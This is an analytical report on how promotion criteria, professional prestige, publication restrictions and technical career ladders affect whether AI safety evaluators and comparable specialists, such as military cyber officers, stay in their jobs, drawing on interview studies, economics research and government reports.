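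Managers can draw the wrong conclusion when they pressure staff to produce more. In Repenning and Sterman's example, a manager needs six more productive hours a week from each worker and applies pressure. The workers find two hours by cutting breaks and web browsing, and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees a gain of six hours and concludes that the staff had been slacking, overestimating how much the pressure reduced slacking by a factor of three. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, the employer knows how noisy each measure is and sets rewards accordingly, whereas this manager does not know what the measure leaves out.

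Over time the mistake affects who gets promoted, because firms that come to depend on last-minute rescues promote the rescuers. One project leader told Repenning and Sterman, "Our culture rewards the heroes. Frankly, that's how I got where I've gotten." These people come to fill senior management, and they tend to favour others like themselves. A new promotion policy would then need approval from a committee whose members were all promoted under the old one.

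Among assurance staff, this would probably favour people who find problems late over people who prevent them early. An evaluator who discovers a dangerous ability a week before release has a dramatic finding to present, while a colleague who persuaded the developers to avoid the problem six months earlier has only a few old messages. This is an inference from case studies of factories and product development departments, which rely largely on interviews and don't compare promotion rates. Still, the same effect should occur wherever there is a gap between work and its visible result, and that gap is large in safety work.

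### What technology workers report

People who work on AI ethics describe conditions much like those in the model. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 25 people, 21 of whom worked mainly on ethics and four on machine learning more generally. Most product teams were friendly towards the ethics staff, but leaders set launch dates with investors in mind, and a team facing a deadline would say it had no time. Companies also set priorities using "North Star" metrics, a few headline numbers such as revenue or monthly users. One interviewee, under the pseudonym Dave, had once been told that getting the chief executive to adopt an ethics metric as a North Star would change everything.

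Staff who tried to produce such numbers struggled. A doctoral student interning at the company had to look for proof that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by slowing the feature down. He saw no such proof while he was there. The company wanted near-certainty about harms that had not yet happened, and without it, the company defaulted to the engagement figures.

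Ali and colleagues conclude that promotions depend on meeting deadlines and improving metrics, so people who stop to examine an ethical concern put their careers at risk. They base this on interviews and observation at industry events, and do not compare the promotion records of ethics staff with those of other staff. The conclusion applies most directly to product staff. This supports the point about separate jobs, because ethics staff needed help from engineers whose own prospects depended on other things. One ethics worker said of asking engineers for help that "you can't ping them too much".

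The interviews contain less evidence about quitting. Dave had left an earlier employer, but he attributed this to the stress of being the person who would have to blow the whistle without protection, and did not mention a blocked promotion. Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews, and many refused because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. Nobody knows whether those who refused were more or less content than those who took part.

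For *Guardrails versus Gatekeepers*, Smith, Luka and colleagues (2026) conducted 25 interviews with product managers and surveyed 303 people. One manager wanted a promotion but said they could not get it without releasing a product, because "promotions and rewards are very tied to shipping stuff". In the survey, 37 per cent named a lack of incentives as an obstacle to using generative AI responsibly, and 77 per cent said it was unclear what "responsibility" looked like. A company could therefore fix its promotion criteria and still leave managers unsure what responsible use requires.

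People who reported clear incentives were more likely to carry out costly practices such as audits, bias tests and adversarial tests, in which staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. The link was not statistically significant for data privacy protection or transparency work. The odds ratios for clear incentives ranged from 1.55 to 4.14. Smith and colleagues describe such ratios as multiples of likelihood, which exaggerates them. If 20 per cent of people without clear incentives did audits, an odds ratio of 4.14 would mean that about 51 per cent of people with clear incentives did, or about two and a half times as many.

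The survey cannot show that the incentives caused the audits, since a company that cares about safety may well have both. Only about half the respondents called themselves product managers, and many worked in manufacturing, retail or finance. Google funded the research. The results are most useful as evidence about the colleagues assurance staff depend on in ordinary companies that use AI.

The complaint is old for this field. Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2021) heard about misaligned incentives in 26 interviews for *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest survey of such research, covering 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025. More than 120 of them mention that companies give responsible AI work lower priority than other AI development.

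That figure counts papers, not companies, and 106 of the 161 studies used interviews, which people with a grievance may be more willing to give. Even so, many research teams heard the same thing over six years, so it probably has some basis. The review also supports the missing step about job choice. Deng and colleagues cite eight studies in which practitioners said that their coworkers avoided responsible AI work and chose work with more resources. The practitioners blamed a shortage of time, staff and support, which could drive people away even under a fair promotion system.

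Most of the studies concern older, predictive kinds of machine learning. Deng and colleagues name OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind among the companies that researchers should study next, and suggest that their speed and high stakes may produce different problems. A company whose customers and regulators ask about catastrophic risk may reward staff who can answer them, while one racing to release a model may treat the same staff as an obstacle.

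### Criteria that credit safety work

Some companies have begun to include responsible AI work in performance reviews. Deng and colleagues cite two studies in which writing good documentation for model evaluations had become a key performance indicator for some staff. People had previously done it mostly on their own initiative, with little reward. Employers can therefore give formal credit for this kind of work, though these companies chose an output that is fairly easy to inspect.

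What the leading AI companies do is harder to learn. Interview studies help little, because researchers such as Ali and colleagues disguise the employers. Companies do publish safety frameworks, which set out how they will keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) describes four usual components: identifying risks, assessing them, reducing them, and making sure the company follows its own rules. It proposes grading each framework from A to F on seven criteria, one of which is whether the people who carry it out have the power to do so.

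A grader assessing a company's safety framework could reasonably consider the company's promotion rules. An evaluator whose next promotion depends on a launch going ahead has a personal reason to interpret an ambiguous result favorably, whatever the framework requires. It would be useful to know who sits on evaluators' promotion committees, whether a finding that delays a release helps or hurts an evaluator's chances of promotion, and whether executives' bonuses depend on following the framework.

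The usual objection to safety metrics is that they invite box-ticking. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a geography teacher in South Carolina who, in 1989, gave pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. Subtler versions of this problem could arise in an AI company. A bonus for each completed evaluation would encourage many short, easy ones, and a bonus for severe findings would encourage evaluators to exaggerate. A bonus for a year without incidents would reward luck and give people a reason not to report incidents.

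The interviews contain signs of the same tendency. When ethics staff showed engineers tools for measuring fairness, some engineers asked what score they had to reach: "Is it 80%? 85%?" Ali and colleagues note that such questions often had no clear answer. At one firm that Repenning and Sterman studied, managers imposed a new development process while keeping demanding deadlines, and engineers worked around the process while appearing to follow it. Another firm appointed "compliance managers" whose whole job was to enforce the process.

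But metrics are not the only cause of box-ticking. Practitioners in Deng and colleagues' review who feared that their work was becoming a "check-the-box" exercise blamed a lack of time and staff. Repenning and Sterman's engineers said much the same, and one of them called the new process good and hoped to work on a project that used it some day. If a company removed its safety metrics but kept the same deadlines, it would probably reduce paperwork without improving safety.

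Organisations could have experienced specialists read the work instead of counting outputs. The specialists could ask whether a test found something that earlier tests had missed, or whether the candidate's early advice changed a design. This would give staff some of the credit they usually lose for preventing problems. Deng and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators ask companies to justify their trade-offs and show how they acted on the risks they found, instead of having them fill in rigid templates. Such reviews take up senior people's time and allow favouritism. They also need reviewers who understand the work, and a small safety team may have only one or two, who are likely to be the candidate's friends or rivals.

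Smith and colleagues' survey recorded each practice only as done or not done, so it cannot show whether clear incentives make work more thorough or only make it look that way. A manager who spent a month attacking a product and one who tried a few hostile prompts in one morning could both have ticked "adversarial testing".

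## Prestige, publication and professional standing

An evaluator can have the same grade and salary as a colleague who builds models but less influence. Colleagues informally rank each other's work, and the ranking affects whom they ask for advice before a launch and which team new recruits try to join. It also affects later job applications, since a hiring manager who has never met a candidate has to rely partly on the old team's reputation in the field.

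Evidence from medicine suggests that a field's status affects recruitment. *Swedish doctors choice of medical speciality and associations with cultural capital* reports a survey of former students of a Stockholm medical school, 286 of whom replied. Seventy per cent saw surgery as high status, while 6 per cent said the same of the lowest-ranked speciality. Earlier research cited in *Sociological analysis of the medical field* found that status plays a vital part in which speciality doctors choose. Employers seem to have most trouble recruiting and keeping specialists in primary care, psychiatry and geriatrics. *Prevention in practice* places public health at the bottom of the hierarchy along with psychiatry, which is discouraging for AI safety staff, whose job is also to prevent harm. But specialities also differ in pay, hours and patients, so low status may explain only part of the difficulty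 in recruiting and keeping staff.

### Abbott's theory of professional purity

The sociologist Andrew Abbott tried to explain such rankings in *Status and Status Strain in the Professions* (1981). He considered whether wealth, power, the status of clients or non-routine work brought high standing, and found exceptions to each, according to a summary in *Achieving professional status* by Borthwick, Nancarrow and colleagues (2009). He argued that professionals esteem colleagues whose work is "pure", meaning free of everything outside the profession's own knowledge. A surgeon sees patients whom other doctors have already diagnosed and referred, so the problem is fairly clear, while a family doctor has to deal with a vague complaint, a worried relative and a request for time off work.

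Abbott also noted that the public tends to admire professionals on the front line, while professionals themselves give more prestige to their leaders and academics. Someone who wants the respect of colleagues therefore has a reason to move away from the work the public values most.

The theory predicts that routine evaluation will rank low within AI safety. Evaluators deal with broken tools, launch dates and product managers, and a test result may depend on how well someone wrote the prompt. Alignment theory, the general study of how to make a system pursue the goals its designers intended, involves much less of this. So does interpretability, the attempt to work out what the numbers inside a model represent, because a researcher can choose a clean question and study it in a small model.

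Published papers only partly fit Abbott's theory. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI released between January 2022 and July 2024. More were about interpretability (19) than safety evaluations (9), as the theory would suggest. But the largest group, with 31 papers, was about making better use of human feedback in training, which also makes products more useful. Only two papers dealt with "safety by design", which includes formal proofs about how a system will behave and is among the purest kinds of safety research. Paper counts are also a poor measure of esteem, because they depend on how many people work on a topic and what their employer lets them publish.

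A rival to Abbott's theory is that professionals esteem colleagues who serve powerful clients. *Work and honor in the law* (2001) tested both theories on lawyers in Chicago and found support for each. The lawyers respected work that was free of non-legal considerations, but also service to large, wealthy organisations, and they looked down on service to people without money or power. An engineer who reruns standard tests for a product team would rank low on either theory. The theories would rank an evaluator who briefs ministers or a chief executive differently, because that job is full of politics but has very powerful clients. Liu (2020), in *Professional Impurities*, argues that some kinds of impure work can raise a professional's status.

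Geoffrey Irving, the UK AI Security Institute's chief scientist, moved closer to policy when he joined the institute, then shifted towards more abstract work once he was there. He had led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and he explains in *Why I joined AISI* that he expected to have much more impact in government because senior researchers were especially scarce in technical work close to policy. All but one of the people he consulted agreed. When he arrived in April 2024, most of the institute's technical work was evaluations, but he came to spend most of his time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough.

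AI researchers may not share a single ranking. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing that ideas should be at the centre of machine-learning research, describes colleagues who trust theorems and benchmark gains because these are harder to manipulate than tailored experiments. Others see the field as closer to engineering and judge work by deployed systems and competitive performance. In a company dominated by the second group, people who build models would probably rank above alignment theorists and evaluators. There appears to be no survey in which AI researchers rank different kinds of safety work, so Abbott's prediction is plausible but untested.

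### Data work and model work

The best evidence of a prestige hierarchy inside AI development predates ChatGPT. For *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (2021), Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues interviewed 53 people between May and July 2020. Of these, 23 were in India or working mainly on projects there, 16 in the United States and 14 in East and West Africa. All applied AI in areas such as cancer detection, road safety and lending, where mistakes could injure people or cause other serious harm. Each interview lasted about 75 minutes and included questions about incentives.

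Interviewees described work on models as the route to prestige and promotion. A paper about a new model brought citations, which helped its author compete for jobs and research residencies. Employers found improvements to data harder to track and rarely rewarded them.

Ninety-two per cent of interviewees had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early problem with data causes compounding problems later, and 45 per cent had experienced two or more. Some teams used clean images to train models to detect eye disease, and the models failed in use when images had specks of dust on them. The slowest cascades took two or three years to appear, and by then the person who had neglected the data might have built a good publication record and changed jobs.

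The closest figure to a measure of how many people look down on data work is the 32 per cent who reported cascades caused by conflicting rewards, often between developers and the partners who collected their data. The 92 per cent figure does not measure this. The 32 per cent share varied from 12.5 per cent in the United States (two of 16 people) to 57 per cent in the African countries (eight of 14). Sambasivan and colleagues recruited partly through personal contacts and do not report whether anyone resigned over the low standing of the work.

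Evaluation resembles data work in several ways. Someone has to write the test questions, check the answers, remove duplicates and find out why a score changed overnight. Other people use the result and may never think about who produced it. If evaluators have the same low standing as data workers, those who joined expecting to do research are the most likely to leave. Borthwick and colleagues heard of something similar among Australian podiatrists. One focus group member said many men in the profession burned out within five years "because of that status thing", having expected more than corns and toenails.

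### What scientists give up in order to publish

Economists have tried to put a price on the freedom to publish, which is one part of professional standing. Comparing the salaries of scientists who may publish with those of scientists who may not can be misleading. Suppose an outstanding biologist is offered $120,000 by a firm that forbids publication and $90,000 by one that allows it, while a less accomplished biologist is offered $80,000 and $60,000 by similar firms. The first takes the $90,000 job with publication, and the second takes the $80,000 job without it. Judging by the accepted salaries alone, freedom to publish seems to add $10,000, but each biologist's offer with publication was 25 per cent lower than the offer without it.

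Stern (2004), in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?*, avoided this error by collecting all the job offers that postdoctoral biologists had received, including those they turned down. The logic is easiest to see in a simple equation for the salary *w* in each offer:

ln *w* = *q* + *bs* + *e*

Here *q* stands for everything about the scientist that raises all their offers, *s* is 1 if the job allows publication and 0 if not, and *e* covers chance differences between employers. Subtracting one of a scientist's offers from another removes *q*, since it is the same in both. This leaves *b*, the effect of publication on pay, plus chance variation that averages out over many scientists. In the example, *b* is about −0.29, which corresponds to a 25 per cent discount.

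Stern reported the same average pay discount in a 1999 working paper for firms that let their scientists publish. The negative relationship between pay and an employer's scientific orientation held when Stern excluded university offers, but it depended critically on comparing offers to the same person. This suggests that more scientific employers also tend to recruit abler people.

*The Price of Silence* reports a survey that asked 1,400 junior life scientists about industry jobs that either allowed or restricted publishing. The extra pay they wanted for a restricted job varied widely, and some would have given up publishing for no extra pay. Those who valued papers mainly for helping them get jobs wanted less than those who valued them as a way to advance knowledge. This makes sense because money can make up for a weaker CV but doesn't share a discovery with anyone else. More capable and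 better-trained scientists also asked for more.

These were answers to a questionnaire, and people may accept less when they have a real offer. Academics made similar trade-offs in a job-choice experiment reported by Research Professional News. They would give up significant amounts of money for good research conditions, and those early in their careers particularly valued choosing their own research agenda.

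The 25 per cent figure may not hold at AI companies, where salaries are much higher and shares can be worth more than the salary. The pattern across individuals is more useful. Many safety researchers presumably want to publish because a warning about a dangerous ability does little good if it reaches only one company. If they resemble the life scientists, a company that restricts publication will have to pay most to keep these researchers and its ablest ones. It could keep others cheaply, including evaluators who care more about influencing a release decision than about writing papers.

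### Findings that the employer can withhold

Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's work on preparing for artificial general intelligence, gave publication limits as one reason for leaving in October 2024, after more than six years there. He wrote that the company had steadily tightened its rules about what his papers could contain (Meyer, 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). He also hoped to be more convincing from outside, because claims that AI's dangers are urgent "are often dismissed as hype when they come from industry".

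OpenAI could have resolved Brundage's first complaint by relaxing its rules, but not his second, which was about who employed him. The company offered to support his independent work with funding, computing credits and early access to models. He had not decided whether to accept, because he worried that the support might compromise his independence or the appearance of it.

Other factors may have contributed to Brundage's resignation. Meyer points out that OpenAI had narrowed his role over the years and given parts of it to newly hired senior staff, and suggests that losing his economic research team may have finally prompted him to leave. That is a journalist's guess, and Brundage did not mention it in his post. He did advise people there to keep working at OpenAI if they took their influence on its culture seriously. His case shows that publication limits can contribute to a resignation,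 but he worked on policy, where a candid paper may embarrass the employer. A researcher who tests models for biological risks may accept secrecy more readily because they have seen what the results could be used for.

Employers have legitimate reasons to withhold safety research. Delaney and colleagues mention that a paper could teach attackers how to get round a safeguard, and that some safety techniques also make models more capable, so publishing them would help competitors or foreign governments. They add that some researchers don't want to write papers.

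The risk of publishing differs between topics. Delaney and colleagues consider interpretability research relatively unproblematic to publish, but think companies should sometimes keep work on resisting attacks private. Two equally good researchers on the same safety team could therefore leave after three years with very different publication records. That difference may affect their standing outside the company more than the purity of their research does, and a better attitude among colleagues would not fix it.

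Delaying publication is a milder restriction than banning it. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months. The rule was not specific to safety. A researcher who waits six months still gets a paper, unless a rival publishes the same result first. For findings that must stay secret permanently, an employer could at least let a senior person describe the quality of the work in a reference. But a reference reaches only one hiring manager at a time, and it doesn't help a researcher who wanted the public to know.

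### "Member of technical staff"

OpenAI and Anthropic both give researchers and engineers the same title, "member of technical staff", as Bell Labs did long before them. This helps evaluators because much of their work is engineering, and engineers often have lower standing in laboratories that separate "research scientists" from "research engineers". A shared title makes it harder for a colleague to dismiss an objection because of who raised it.

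A company that gives model builders and evaluators the same title can still grade and pay them differently. Colleagues soon learn who gets computing time and whose objections can delay a launch, but outsiders learn much less. A model builder with a famous paper hardly needs a senior title, while an evaluator with no papers may have few other ways to prove a promotion. When titles are uniform, the next employer has to rely on publications and personal contacts, so limits on publishing do more harm to the people they affect most. But a uniform title may help evaluators who want to move into model building, because it doesn't identify them as testers. Nobody appears to have measured whether such titles make safety staff stay longer.

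### Safety research at conferences

The idea that safety work has low standing is partly out of date. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted at ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics from 2020 to 2025. Safety papers rose from 0.5 to 6.4 per cent of the total and overtook ethics papers. The conferences also grew, so the number of safety papers rose from about 35 in 2020 to about 1,300 in 2025.

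Silva and Oduro criticize this trend, arguing that safety research has drawn attention away from present harms, especially to Black people, so they have no obvious motive to make the field look good. They define safety broadly, as aligning, interpreting and securing highly capable systems, and the models sorted papers by title and abstract alone. Acceptance is also an imperfect sign of esteem. The ten conferences accepted nearly three times as many papers in 2025 as in 2020, so one more paper may impress a hiring manager less than it used to. Even so, a young researcher can now build a conventional academic record in AI safety, which was much harder in 2020.

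Some companies also have reasons to treat safety researchers as stars. Delaney and colleagues expected a good safety reputation to help a company attract talent and customers, and Anthropic has continued to draw alignment researchers from OpenAI. A researcher who is well known outside the company does more for its reputation but will also find it easier to leave.

Not all safety staff share in the new prestige. Silva and Oduro found that 94 per cent of safety papers relied on automated metrics. This suits researchers who can score thousands of model answers by computer. A biologist who spends months checking a model's designs against laboratory results will produce fewer papers, and may not be free to publish the most important ones. Responsible AI staff who work on discrimination and other present harms have seen their subject become less prominent relative to safety at the same conferences.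 A company could therefore have famous safety researchers and still struggle to keep the people who run its tests.

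## Technical career ladders and military promotion rules

Even testers who have a fair manager and the respect of their colleagues can reach a grade where they must leave testing to be promoted. In many companies the higher grades go to people who manage staff, and in the armed forces they usually go to people who have commanded a unit. Specialists at this point can take a job they may dislike or do badly, or stay where they are. Some companies have added a second career ladder so that specialists can be promoted without leaving their field. The US armed forces have mostly kept a single ladder for officers, along with a rule that makes it hard to stay at the same rank.

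### The dual ladder

A dual ladder has parallel grades for managers and technical specialists, so a senior researcher with no staff can have the same rank and pay as the head of a department. Companies began using it in the mid-twentieth century. Katz, Tushman and Allen (1990), in *Exploring the Dynamics of Dual Ladders*, explain the problem it was meant to solve. Good engineers were reluctantly moving into management because they saw no other route to higher pay and status. Their companies lost them as engineers, and some turned out to be poor managers.

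Katz and colleagues also describe how the technical ladder tends to decay. A promoted manager usually gets more staff and power, while a promoted specialist gets more freedom to choose problems but often has less influence. Senior managers then start using the technical ladder for other purposes, such as rewarding loyalty or placing people who failed in management. Once that happens, engineers may take a technical promotion as a sign that they were not good enough to manage.

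Giving up influence for freedom is an especially poor trade for an evaluator, because a test protects people only if someone acts on the result. A mathematician, by contrast, can do excellent work that the rest of the company ignores.

Katz and colleagues studied promotion at a large research and development facility with 345 technical staff. On one random day a week for 15 weeks, they recorded who talked to whom about work. When they followed up five years later, almost 37 per cent of the staff had left. Among the engineers who stayed and were 27 to 45 at the start, 10 of the 24 whose supervisors had risen on the technical ladder had also risen on it, compared with 8 of the other 112. All but one of the supervisors with the widest contacts inside and outside the company went into management.

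These are small numbers from one employer, but they suggest that a technical ladder can lose influence unintentionally because the best-connected people climb the management ladder. They also suggest that a young evaluator's prospects depend on having a boss who has stayed technical, which a new safety team may lack.

### What engineers said they wanted

For *The dual ladder* (1985), a working paper that became a journal article in 1986, Allen and Katz surveyed staff at nine large American organisations to find out whether engineers wanted a technical ladder at all. According to a blog post, *Dual Ladder Delusion* (2006), each person rated three career paths on a scale from 1 to 7: rising on the technical ladder, rising on the managerial ladder, or working on challenging and exciting projects "irrespective of promotion". Of 2,157 people, 45.8 per cent preferred the projects, 32.6 per cent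 preferred management and 21.6 per cent preferred the technical ladder.

The abstract by Allen and Katz gives a sample of nearly 1,500 engineers and scientists, while the blog's larger figure includes managers. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare cover ten organisations and give almost the same split, with 48 per cent for projects, 32 per cent for management and 20 per cent for the technical ladder. So the result does not seem to depend much on who was counted.

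Older engineers were more likely to prefer projects. That could have been a difference between generations, so Allen and Katz (1991), in *The treble ladder revisited*, asked 84 of the original respondents again after nine years. Their answers had shifted in the direction the first survey's results would predict, which favours ageing as the explanation. But those 84 were a small part of the original group, and some may have lost interest in promotion because they had stopped expecting it. Allen and Katz did find that being promoted or passed over affected people's preferences, though not always as expected.

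If AI evaluators resemble these engineers, only about one in five would put a technical ladder first. An employer might do more for many of the others by letting them choose what to test or giving them early access to new models. This costs less than a promotion, but it won't satisfy someone whose pay depends on their grade. The surveys measured what people wanted but not whether they left when they didn't get it, and nobody appears to have asked AI safety staff the same question.

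### Promotion boards and up-or-out

An American military officer cannot easily ignore promotion and spend a career on interesting projects. The Defense Officer Personnel Management Act of 1980 gave the services common rules for promoting officers and for removing those who are not promoted. When a group of officers has served long enough in a grade, a board of at least five more senior officers reads their files and recommends the best qualified. Officers are typically considered for major after about 10 years of service, for lieutenant colonel after about 16 and for colonel after about 22.

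The system's guidelines are to promote about 80 per cent of those considered for major, 70 per cent for lieutenant colonel and 50 per cent for colonel. If nobody left voluntarily, 28 per cent (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5) of the captains considered for major would become colonels. Under the "up-or-out" rule, a captain or major whom two boards pass over must normally leave the service, unless they are close to qualifying for a pension or the service chooses to keep them at their present grade. The rule is meant to keep the officer corps fairly young and stop older officers from blocking the promotion of younger ones.

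Officers also usually move to a new post every two to four years. The 1980 act did not create this custom, but the custom complements it because promotion boards can compare officers more easily when they have all held the same kinds of post. A 1986 law added another expected post by generally requiring officers to serve in a joint assignment with other services before becoming generals or admirals.

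A hypothetical Army officer, Captain Ruiz, joins at 22, becomes a captain after four years and goes to a unit that tests software for picking out vehicles in drone video. In her seventh year, the Army offers her command of a company of about 100 soldiers. She turns it down because the software has its most important test the next spring, and nobody else understands why it failed the last one. In her tenth year, a board considers 100 captains for 80 promotions to major. Nearly all the others have commanded a company, and their superiors have described their performance in terms every board member recognises. Ruiz's superiors have praised her for finding a fault in a program that most of the board has never heard of. The board passes her over, and so does another a year later. She leaves at 34 with 12 years' service, eight short of the 20 she needs for a lifetime pension.

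The law required the board to choose the best-qualified officers, but the expectation that Ruiz would have commanded a company came from Army custom. If she had competed only against other testers, her file would have looked much stronger, because few of them would have commanded a company either. Up-or-out would still have put 20 of the 100 at risk, but they would probably have been the weaker testers.

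Taking the command might have saved her career, but the test unit would still have lost her for a year or two, and perhaps for good. Federal Times' *Go cyber* covered Senator John McCain's complaint at a May 2017 hearing that none of the 127 Air Force cyber officers who had finished a first tour in the cyber mission force had gone back to a cyber job. Attrition figures don't count internal transfers like these.

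The same rules affect who commands the specialists. Officers with no hands-on cyber experience command cyber units, which FDD (2024), a Washington think tank, compares to giving an infantry unit to an officer who has never fired a rifle. It blames this on the services' failure to recruit, train, promote and keep talented cyber staff. A commander without hands-on experience will find it harder to write a report that shows a promotion board how good a specialist is.

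### Retention of military cyber specialists

Nobody seems to have published retention figures for military AI testers, so cyber specialists are the closest comparison. Both groups need scarce technical skills and can earn more outside the military. The comparison is imperfect because many cyber specialists are enlisted and don't face officer promotion boards.

GAO's *Military Cyber Personnel* (2022) compares the services' authorised posts with their actual staffing from 2017 to 2021. Most Army, Navy and Air Force cyber fields had filled at least 80 per cent of their posts, but some had filled far fewer.

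| Cyber career field | Rank | Authorised posts filled, fiscal year 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Marine Corps cyberspace officers | Officer | Over 100% |
| Army cyber operations specialists | Enlisted | 98% |
| Air Force cyber warfare operations | Enlisted | 93% |
| Army cyber warfare technicians | Warrant officer | 68% |
| Marine Corps defensive cyber operators | Enlisted | 56% |
| Army information protection technicians | Warrant officer | 54% |

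These are staffing rates, so a field that replaced half its experienced people with beginners could still report 98 per cent.

A career field can be almost fully staffed and still have serious shortages in particular jobs. The Army's cyber operations specialists fill eight jobs at US Cyber Command, the headquarters for military cyber operations. Officials there told GAO that three of these jobs, which they considered especially valuable, were critically short of people. The Army, Air Force and Marine Corps tracked staff by career field rather than by job, so their personnel headquarters could not readily see such shortages. Shortages of AI testers would be just as hard to see if the testers were spread across several larger career fields.

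#### Service obligations

The services have some power to keep the people they train. GAO examined the "interactive on-net operator", one of Cyber Command's most critical jobs. Training and certification take one to nearly three years, and officials estimated the cost at $220,000 to $500,000 per person. In return, the Navy and Air Force required three more years of active service, enough for about one posting after the course.

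The Army had only a general rule on required service after training, which GAO estimated would keep an officer in service for about 1.9 years and an enlisted soldier for 2.4. Army career counsellors struggled to apply the rule because the course was not on the official list and had long breaks between its parts. Some officers left soon after finishing a year-long course costing hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Marine Corps required no extra service, so a marine who started training as early as possible would have about 13 months left to serve afterwards.

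A service obligation delays departures but doesn't make people want to stay. It can also discourage people from applying. Army officials said that two cyber fields had few applicants partly because soldiers who transferred into them had to commit to another 36 months of service.

#### Bonuses and skill pay

The military services spent at least $160 million a year on cyber retention bonuses from 2017 to 2021, and officials told GAO that they still had trouble keeping qualified people. In 2017 the Army paid $2.9 million to 100 cyber operations specialists, an average of $29,000 each. In 2021 it paid $3.5 million to 72 specialists, an average of about $48,600 each. The Army was also directing larger bonuses to people with more advanced skills, so the drop in recipients does not prove that bonuses had stopped working.

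A bonus can be worth paying even if most of the people who take it would have stayed anyway. Army officials said it cost about $400,000 to replace a specialist qualified as an on-net operator, while the retention bonus for one was $92,000 over six years. Paying the bonus to 100 people costs $9.2 million, the same as replacing 23, so on these figures it pays for itself if at least 23 of the 100 would otherwise have left. Nobody knows whether that many would have. GAO recommended in 2017 that the Pentagon measure whether such payments were efficient, but five years later the Pentagon had not done so.

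The newest scheme, Cyber Mastery Incentive Pay (C-MIP), began on 1 October 2026 and pays people more as they become more proficient. It resembles a technical ladder only in pay, because rank stays the same. Lawrence (2026), in *The Pentagon's new cyber mastery incentive model promised a 'new era.'*, reported that cyber troops in at least one service expected significant cuts because the new pay was replacing older incentives. Ceder (2026), in *'Nobody's losing pay'*, put the reported losses at up to $1,000 a month for some soldiers, though the head of Army Cyber Command denied that anyone's pay would fall. Two weeks after the launch, the Pentagon let the services keep their old payments for a year, according to Lawrence (2026), in *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP 'transition plan'*. It is too early to know whether the scheme will keep people, but specialists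 who can't predict next year's pay have another reason to look at outside offers.

Supervisors sometimes offer people more time in cyber work instead of more money. Army and Navy officials told GAO that they could occasionally make unofficial agreements to extend someone's posting or find them another post in the same place. This gives people something close to what Allen and Katz's engineers wanted, but a new supervisor may not honour the agreement, and a promotion board has no obligation to.

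### The exceptions Congress allowed in 2018

In 2018 Congress loosened the rules for promoting officers through the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019. The Air Force asked RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the Pentagon, to examine five of the new options. They included letting officers opt out of a promotion board, promoting people earlier on merit, giving recruits more credit for skills they already had, and creating new competitive categories, which are groups of officers who compete only with one another.

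Opting out of the promotion board would have helped Captain Ruiz only if she wanted to command later. An officer can ask to skip a board to finish an assignment or course of study that the service values, without being counted as passed over. Ruiz could have completed the test, commanded a company and then faced the board with a conventional record. If she never wanted to command anyone, opting out would only have delayed the same result by a few years.

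A separate competitive category would have helped her more because it changes whom she competes against. The act also allowed the services to give officers in chosen categories up to five chances at promotion instead of the usual two. In 2020 the Air Force split its main promotion pool into six, so its cyber officers no longer compete directly with pilots. There seems to be no published evidence on whether this has kept more technical officers in the service. The effect would be hard to isolate because bonuses and the civilian job market were changing over the same years.

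Stassis (2026), in *Air Force should regard AI as readiness issue across critical career fields*, reports that RAND has since proposed "stackable" certificates, which would let people build knowledge of AI and other advanced technology over time within their existing careers. This would suit officers who keep changing posts, but it would do little for their promotion unless boards gave the certificates some weight against command experience.

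### Warrant officers

Warrant officers rank between enlisted personnel and commissioned officers and usually specialise in a technical field. They are the closest thing the US armed forces have to a technical career ladder. The Army, Navy, Marine Corps and Coast Guard have long had them, but the Air Force's last warrant officer retired in 1980, after the service decided that its senior enlisted personnel and commissioned officers could cover the work.

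The Air Force announced in February 2024 that it was bringing back the rank of warrant officer, at first only for cyber and information technology. *The Air Force Brought Back Warrant Officers After 45 Years* (Wile, 2026) explains that it wanted technical experts who were outside both the officers' path to command and the senior enlisted job of leading people. Some members of its cyber force had complained in focus groups on retention that promotion forced them to become supervisors. *Air Force eyes picking first cyber warrant officer cohort this summer* (Cohen, 2024) reported that the new warrant officers were also supposed to connect narrow specialities, such as defensive cyber operations and communications for deployed units.

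By September 2026 the Air Force had about 245 warrant officers, which shows that it could fill the new posts. But the earliest appointments are only about two years old, and the main test of whether it can keep these officers will come when they are free to leave for better-paid jobs.

The Army's experience shows that a service can create a good technical ladder and still be unable to get enough people onto it. The Army had warrant officers throughout the period GAO studied, and they were in the two Army cyber fields with the largest staffing gaps. Officials blamed the gaps on high demand for warrant officers across the Army and on the pandemic, which had cancelled or delayed their training. Neither explanation suggests that the rank itself drives people away.

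A commission that proposed a separate US Cyber Force would go further, giving management to commissioned officers and technical work to warrant officers, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *A Cyber Force With No Enlisted?*. The force would have no enlisted ranks, because the commissioners saw no good reason to keep them when the same people could serve as warrant officers, Task & Purpose reported. This would remove the ceiling on specialists' promotion, but Katz and colleagues' findings suggest that if specialists and managers never swap roles, the specialists may end up with high grades and little say in what the force does.

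### The Army's AI officers and the people who test AI

The Army created a career field for AI and machine-learning officers (49B) on 31 October 2025. DefenseScoop's *Army creates AI career field, pathway for officers to join* (2025) reported that serving officers could apply in January and early February 2026, and that strong technical or academic backgrounds would be an advantage. Those selected were to change fields by 1 October 2026 and complete the transition within the following year. The Army was also considering warrant officers for the work, and had not made clear how many officers it wanted. No results for the first group appear to have been published, and it is too early to judge retention.

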